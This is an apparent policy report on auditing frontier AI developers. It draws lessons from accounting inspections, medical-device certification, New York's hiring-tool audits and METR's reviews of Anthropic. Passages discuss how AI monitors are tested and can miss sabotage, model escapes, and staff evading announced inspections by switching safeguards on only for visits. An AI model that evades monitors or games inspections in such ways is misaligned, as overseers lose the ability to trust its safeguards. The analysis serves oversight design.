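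The PCAOB learns much more from inspections. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors examine the firm as a whole, including how it trains and pays its staff, and separately review some of its audits in detail, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They pick most of these audits for their apparent risk and the rest at random. The firm can't influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*.

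The most serious kind of finding about an audit, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the profession's own Center for Audit Quality, points out that the company's accounts may still have been correct. Similarly, if an auditor confirmed that Larkspur's biology filter was on all year without opening the June logs, the audit would be deficient even if the filter had been on.

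Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
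| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Because inspectors look for risky audits, these rates probably overstate how often the firms' ordinary audits are deficient. They still show that official standing doesn't guarantee good work. BDO was a registered firm with long experience when inspectors found deficiencies in 25 of the 29 audits they reviewed in 2023. The PCAOB also found faults in 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

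### Did inspections improve audits?

The deficiency rates can't settle this, because they also depend on which audits inspectors choose and how strict they are. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) reports that the combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022. By then the PCAOB had been inspecting them for almost two decades.

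Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of quality. One is whether auditors warn investors that a client may go out of business, which an auditor who wants to please the client would prefer not to do. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments refused to allow it. The auditors it could inspect gave more of these warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls.

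Inspections may also drive out poor auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB. The firms that left seemed of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that investors found the accounts more credible.

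The evidence for the published inspection reports is weaker. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that audit firms did not gain or lose clients in response to them. But in later interviews, summarised in Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, audit committee chairs said trends in deficiencies were useful for judging their auditors.

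None of these studies was a randomised experiment, but together they are fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits. The benefit seems to come from auditors knowing that someone may inspect their files, and registration alone does not create that expectation. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry and complaints but no routine inspections, so it lacks the part of the American system best supported by evidence.

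### When the inspector changes

The fall in deficiencies in 2025 may not be a complete success. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, that chance alone would produce such a large fall for the Big Four only once in 14,000 times. The calculation is rough because inspectors don't choose most audits at random, but something besides luck probably contributed to the fall.

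EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog suggests instead that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). Firms see draft reports and can ask the board to remove findings, and the blog speculates that some succeeded. It cites no direct evidence, because the law keeps these exchanges secret.

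Other signs of a gentler approach are easier to confirm. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five afterwards. Her permanent successor, Jim Logothetis, took over in February 2026 after forty years at EY, according to the SEC. EY improved the most of the Big Four. No public evidence shows that Logothetis influenced EY's result, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

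In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis argued that inspectors should concentrate on audit firms' systems of quality control. Inspectors now judge how well a whole firm works from a non-statistical sample of its audits, which he considers inadequate. Under his proposal, they would still review individual audits, mainly to check how the system works in practice.

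His argument has some merit, since a firm with poor supervision will keep producing poor audits. But the PCAOB has loosened its rules for quality-control systems. In September, it dropped a requirement for the largest firms to have an "external" quality-control function, meaning someone independent to help oversee their systems (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*), and they take effect on 15 December.

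An overseer of AI auditors could take the same shift too far. Under SB 813, California's verification organisations will describe their methods to the state each year, but nobody has to repeat their work. An organisation can describe its method well even if its staff don't follow it. The state should at least reopen a few assessments every year and publish how many it found deficient, along with any findings it later withdrew.

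### The breast implants that passed every inspection

Official approval of the auditor made little difference in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In the EU, a medical device with significant risks needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has designated as competent. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

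PIP obtained approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone, then filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, French government inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants.

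A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes to see what silicone the company was buying. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

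An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

TÜV Rheinland had plenty of experience, so more thorough accreditation might not have helped. It mostly checked documents and procedures that PIP had prepared for it. An AI auditor could make the same mistake if Larkspur gave the team that runs the biology filter a week's notice of every inspection. The team could switch the filter on for the visit and off afterwards, and a qualified auditor would find it working.

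### Europe tightens the rules and runs short of certifiers

The EU responded in stages. In 2013 it gave the European Commission and experts from other countries a role in assessing notified bodies, because a national authority might be too lenient with its local certifiers. It also recommended unannounced visits at least once every three years.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further. A joint team, with at least one expert from the Commission and one from another member state, now assesses each applicant alongside the applicant's national authority. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. They must also rotate audit team members at appropriate intervals, and a lead auditor generally may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

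These rules address the faults that PIP exposed, but they reduced the number of certifiers, known as notified bodies. Every notified body had to apply again, and when the regulation took effect in May 2021 only about 20 had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Hospitals risked losing devices because no notified body had time to examine them, even though nobody suspected the devices were unsafe.

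In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to obtain new certificates. Many devices therefore stayed on the market under the weaker certificates the regulation was meant to replace. By 2025 there were about 50 notified bodies again, so the shortage of certifiers was at least partly temporary.

Legislators who license AI verifiers could face the same problem. If they set a high standard at once, few organisations will qualify and the government will have to postpone the audits, but if they approve everyone, the licence will mean little. A provisional licence for one kind of audit would be a reasonable compromise. An organisation that had shown it could assess biological safeguards could start with those and add other risks as it hired people.

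### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the longest experience of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

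The auditor calculates how often the tool favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it recommends 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Ratios below 0.8 can suggest unlawful discrimination under a federal rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". It therefore requires auditors to be independent but not to prove that they are competent. The audit's arithmetic is simple, but an auditor still has to decide which data to use and whether those data represent the employer's applicants.

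For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers then checked their findings and contacted the employers. Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

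The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, only one might need an audit, because it gives the software's score slightly more weight. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how it makes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

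*Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for a situation in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate what share of covered employers do.

Employers also had good reasons to decide they were not covered. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, which looks suspiciously low because auditors in a companion study said many tools on the market did worse. Some auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

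### The city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. His staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

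The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. The department had not used its own procedures for these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. It had also picked companies already known to have published audits, so it checked the employers most likely to have tried to comply.

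*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that no one had complained about. It argued that it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although relying on complaints was unlikely to produce such evidence.

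Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use revenue and computing power to decide who needs an audit, and a company can't escape those thresholds by describing its decisions differently. A regulator may still have to rely on the developer's own report of how much computing power it used. Developers also have discretion over what their frameworks promise, and those promises determine most of what a compliance auditor can check. A regulator could reduce this discretion by requiring every developer above the threshold to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Outsiders could then see who had claimed an exemption and challenge it.

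### How many evaluators there are

METR, which has the deepest access of any outside evaluator, employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported in October 2026. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. METR's funding has grown even faster, from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

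Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks METR's team at Anthropic is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience to draw on, while METR's six must design their own tests and keep up with everything Anthropic writes about its training runs, incidents and test results. In Krell's experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance". He wants the team to grow as Anthropic's models become more capable.

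Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but a small team can draw a sound conclusion from a random sample. If METR checked 300 agent sessions chosen at random and found that the monitor had covered them all, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the monitor was missing fewer than 1 per cent of sessions. It could not conclude that nothing terrible had happened in the other sessions. A small team can therefore check routine safeguards adequately, but it is much less suited to finding a single hidden act of sabotage.

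Auditors also need the right skills, however many of them there are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, wants evaluators whose expertise suits the system they are assessing. She pointed out that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so testing the model alone may be misleading. Testing the whole agent costs more and requires people who also understand that software.

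### An illustration of the shortage

In an example with invented numbers, six developers must each have three resident specialist evaluators for each of four risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and theft of the model. Each developer would then have 12 evaluators, twice as many as METR has at Anthropic.

| Rule | Specialists needed |
|---|---|
| Each specialist can divide their time between two developers | 36 |
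| Each can serve only one developer at a time | 72 |
| They must also spend six months away from developers after every two-year posting | 90 |
| Other specialists must also repeat a fifth of the work | 108 |

A ban on serving two companies at once doubles the number of specialists needed from 36 to 72. Breaks between postings add a quarter, bringing it to 90, because 24 months of work takes 30 months of a specialist's time. Repeating a fifth of the work brings the total to 108, more than twice METR's full-time staff.

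If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, the group would cost $54 million, less than a sixth of the PCAOB's budget. Six frontier developers could easily pay for this through a levy. It would be harder to find 27 people who understand biological weapons, can test an AI model, and are willing to turn down jobs at the companies they assess.

The shortage would be worse if the ban applied to whole organisations, because SecureBio could then assess only one of the six developers, and the other five would need different biological evaluators. The Government Accountability Office's proposed yearly count of licensed verifiers would be more useful if it counted specialists in each risk, since a high total could include only one team able to assess biological safeguards.

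### Where more evaluators could come from

Training would produce the most independent recruits, but it takes years. A biologist could learn to run an existing test in a few months, but would need longer to learn to recognise when a test is too easy. Courses should therefore end with a practical examination, which would be better evidence of competence than a certificate of attendance. Examiners could give trainees a model with a planted fault and a folder of misleading documents, and see who finds the fault. If a programme took 40 people a year and half went on to work for evaluators, it would need more than five years to supply the 108 specialists in the illustration, even if none left.

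Developers could supply experienced people much sooner by lending their staff to evaluators. But staff on loan would still depend on their employer for promotion, as Boeing's certification staff did, which would give them a reason to please it. Other developers would also not want a rival's engineers reading their training code. People who leave a developer for good have less to gain from pleasing it, though they may still own shares in it and have friends there.

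Even a permanent move can create problems. After poor inspection results, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review. Other PCAOB staff, including an inspector who was hoping for a job at KPMG, later leaked more lists. KPMG staff then revised files for some of the audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. AI evaluators should keep their plans for surprise inspections from colleagues who are negotiating for jobs with developers. Employees on loan would be safer teaching and building tools than judging any company's safety.

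Accounting firms are the quickest source of large numbers of auditors. Their staff could do most compliance checks, leaving specialists to judge whether a safeguard such as Larkspur's filter works well. But some large firms also do other business with developers, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The inspection results also suggest that even large firms with qualified staff can do poor work when they don't supervise it adequately.

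AI tools could help with the volume of records that worries Krell. Suppose Larkspur's agents complete a million sessions a month and an AI model flags 1 per cent as suspicious. Six evaluators who each read 50 flagged sessions a day would need about 33 working days to finish that month's 10,000. They would fall further behind every month unless they read only a sample or improved the filter.

They would also need to know how much misconduct the AI had missed. They could hide 100 examples of known misconduct among the sessions. If the AI flagged only 80, they would need to be cautious about assuming that the sessions it hadn't flagged were clean.

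*PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job. In AI safety audits, AI should probably search logs and check that records are complete. Accountants could follow up the gaps, leaving the few people who understand biological weapons or loss of control free to decide what the findings mean.

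## What a bad finding should oblige a developer to do

Even a competent auditor achieves little if the developer can read the report and carry on as before. If an auditor finds that Larkspur's test for biological risk is too easy, Larkspur might have to do nothing or might have to stop training its models, depending on which laws and agreements apply to it.

### From publicity to a halt

| Consequence | What Larkspur would face | Designs that rely on it |
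|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers, recruits and journalists learn of the fault | Embedded evaluators; Illinois' compulsory audits |
| Disclosure to a regulator | An official learns of the fault and may investigate | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act; Illinois, with a redacted copy |
| Loss of legal protection or insurance | A weaker defence in court, or more expensive cover | The 2025 version of California's SB 813 |
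| A duty to fix | Penalties if it leaves the fault alone | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act; government inspectors |
| A halt | It may not train, use or release the model | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders; the European Commission's power to withdraw a model |

Under California's registration law, a bad finding may have none of these consequences, because the auditor reports only to the client.

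Publicity works best on a developer with a reputation to protect. In Gujarat, honest pollution readings had the most effect on plants that the regulator might have closed, which suggests that reporting a bad finding to a regulator matters mainly because of what the regulator can do in response.

An insurer that read the report could charge Larkspur more or refuse to cover it, so the fault would cost Larkspur money without any official having to act. But insurers set prices from past claims, AI catastrophes have produced none, and no design so far relies on insurance.

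Requiring the developer to fix the problem is more direct. Under the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, including for models used only inside the company.

### The legal shield that California dropped

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true.

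Suppose a criminal used Larkspur's model to make a poison, and an injured man sued the company. Ordinarily he would try to prove that Larkspur had been careless, for instance by using a test that was too easy. Under the 2025 bill, Larkspur could have used its certificate as a defence, which would have failed only if the harm resulted from intentional misconduct.

Supporters wanted the shield because without it a developer would pay to have someone look for faults and get little in return. The shield would give developers a reason to seek verification without the state having to compel them. A bad finding would also have consequences, because a developer that lost its certificate would lose its defence too. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that the arrangement aligned legal protection with business incentives.

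The argument against the shield is that it lets a company gain immunity by paying for a certificate. Larkspur would choose and pay the certifier, while the injured man would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The French implant maker PIP kept its certificates throughout its fraud. The exception for intentional misconduct would have let PIP's patients sue, but not the patients of a merely careless manufacturer. A shield also weakens the legal incentive to do more than the certificate requires.

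By January 2026 the state Senate's floor analysis no longer listed the shield among the provisions, and it didn't explain why. The analysis still included an older cost estimate, which warned that a "rebuttable presumption" could bring the courts more cases and more complex ones. Under such a presumption, a court assumes the developer took care unless the injured person proves otherwise.

The bill's opponents included Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. TechEquity Action and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy also opposed it, although both backed the state's register of auditors. The most likely explanation is that the shield lost the bill more support than it gained. Industry groups also opposed the bill, and TechNet complained in January that it "lacks clear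 incentives", so the change did not satisfy them either.

Under the final law, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Larkspur could tell the jury about its audit, but the injured man could still argue that the test was too easy. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

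This compromise seems fairer to injured people, but it discourages the developers who most need an audit from getting one. If the man's lawyers obtained a critical report, they could use it to show that Larkspur knew about the fault. A company that expects a critical report may therefore prefer not to hire an auditor, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then didn't publish them. A compulsory audit removes that choice without giving anybody immunity.

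### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the procedure:

- A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.
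- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- Every order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.
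- The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can then review it, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's audit rules. Wilful violations would be crimes. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

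If the Secretary issued a provisional order against Larkspur on 5 March, it would expire on 19 April. A final order issued on 19 April would last until 18 July. Larkspur could therefore face a halt of four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear how close a disaster would have to be. Read literally, the definition could cover a model that poses a risk today, even if any disaster is years away. A judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

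The Secretary's power to halt work covers all frontier developers, but only the very largest must have a licensed verifier. If Larkspur were still small, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from an incident report, an intelligence agency or the press.

Amuse on X objects that for a small developer a halt is much worse than a delay. Investors leave and engineers find other jobs, so winning the case later may not save the company. The newsletter accepts that the government needs emergency powers, but argues that any order stopping development should get early and effective review, and that the review of provisional orders is too limited. A guaranteed hearing within, say, ten days would answer much of this objection.

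*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* makes the opposite complaint, that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. A developer must report that a model has escaped its control even if nobody was hurt, but an escape with no prospect of catastrophe would not justify an emergency order. Verifiers may also hesitate to use the word "imminent" because the consequence is so severe. A verifier with two clients might instead call a risk serious and only recommend a correction. It would have less reason to hesitate if the regulator could also impose milder restrictions, such as limiting which staff may use a model.

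### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what happens when an evaluator reaches an unwelcome conclusion and has no power to enforce it.

Anthropic's scaling policy, its frontier AI framework, contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, to two years' worth of baseline improvement in one year. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

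In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

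A gap of 0.03 means little when the estimates are so uncertain. METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In November, Cotra wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

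In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

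The February report needed better evidence and clearer writing. METR reviewed both the report and Anthropic's planned changes, and still thought the report inadequate. METR had also recommended indicators that would give earlier warning, and Anthropic's August report included some. The August finding called for more than a rewrite, because crossing the threshold is supposed to change what Anthropic does.

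### What Anthropic did next

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to have "eyes on everything", meaning that it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for threats from both staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports with external review. Anthropic recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As Zinner describes them, Anthropic's own plans at the threshold do not include a halt.

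Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He does think it matters that the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can veto big advances in capability. But all three are part of Anthropic's own governance. The company can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

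On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its current models. The disclosure came in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so securities law may have prompted this disclosure more than the scaling policy did. In the amendment, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

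Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met a goal of matching its outside bug hunters at finding ways round its biological and chemical safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system to do this and did its own assessment of the result.

Anthropic took much bigger steps at the end of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release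 of new frontier models.

These steps put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. METR's findings may have contributed to them, but Amodei described the training delay as a proactive decision to meet a higher standard and said no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic can end both pauses whenever it likes, whether or not METR thinks the new safeguards are good enough.

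In the 5 November statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against the scaling policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included the forecasts behind the threshold decision, which were among the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of acceleration.

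The case gives some hope that publicity can work, since a company preparing to sell shares admitted that it had met the threshold and then slowed down. But Anthropic itself decided when it had met the threshold, how to respond and for how long. A developer that cared less about its reputation for safety could have read the same review and changed nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would not have stopped such a developer with an emergency order. Faster research alone is not a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition, and METR thought the risk from the July models was low. A licensed verifier could still have found the developer's safeguards inadequate and recommended corrections.

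### Matching the duty to the finding

A developer whose report rests on poor evidence should have to publish a correction by a fixed date, alongside the auditor's response. Stopping a training run would be out of proportion to an error such as a miscounted survey answer.

If an auditor finds it plausible that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should take the precautions for that threshold unless it can persuade the auditor otherwise. A false alarm would waste some money and time, but missing a real crossing could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards meant for it. METR's review would have triggered this rule on 5 November, five days before Anthropic disclosed its own decision. A stricter rule that also counted a developer's own doubts would have applied in August, when Anthropic conceded in its private report that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two.

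A developer should have a deadline for fixing a known fault in a safeguard. A regulator could give Larkspur 30 days to replace its biology test, and forbid it to release new models after that until an auditor had confirmed the correction. Larkspur should be able to appeal, but not to keep releasing models while the appeal is pending. The regulator would also have to enforce the deadline, unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who found problems but were too slow to make the bank fix them.
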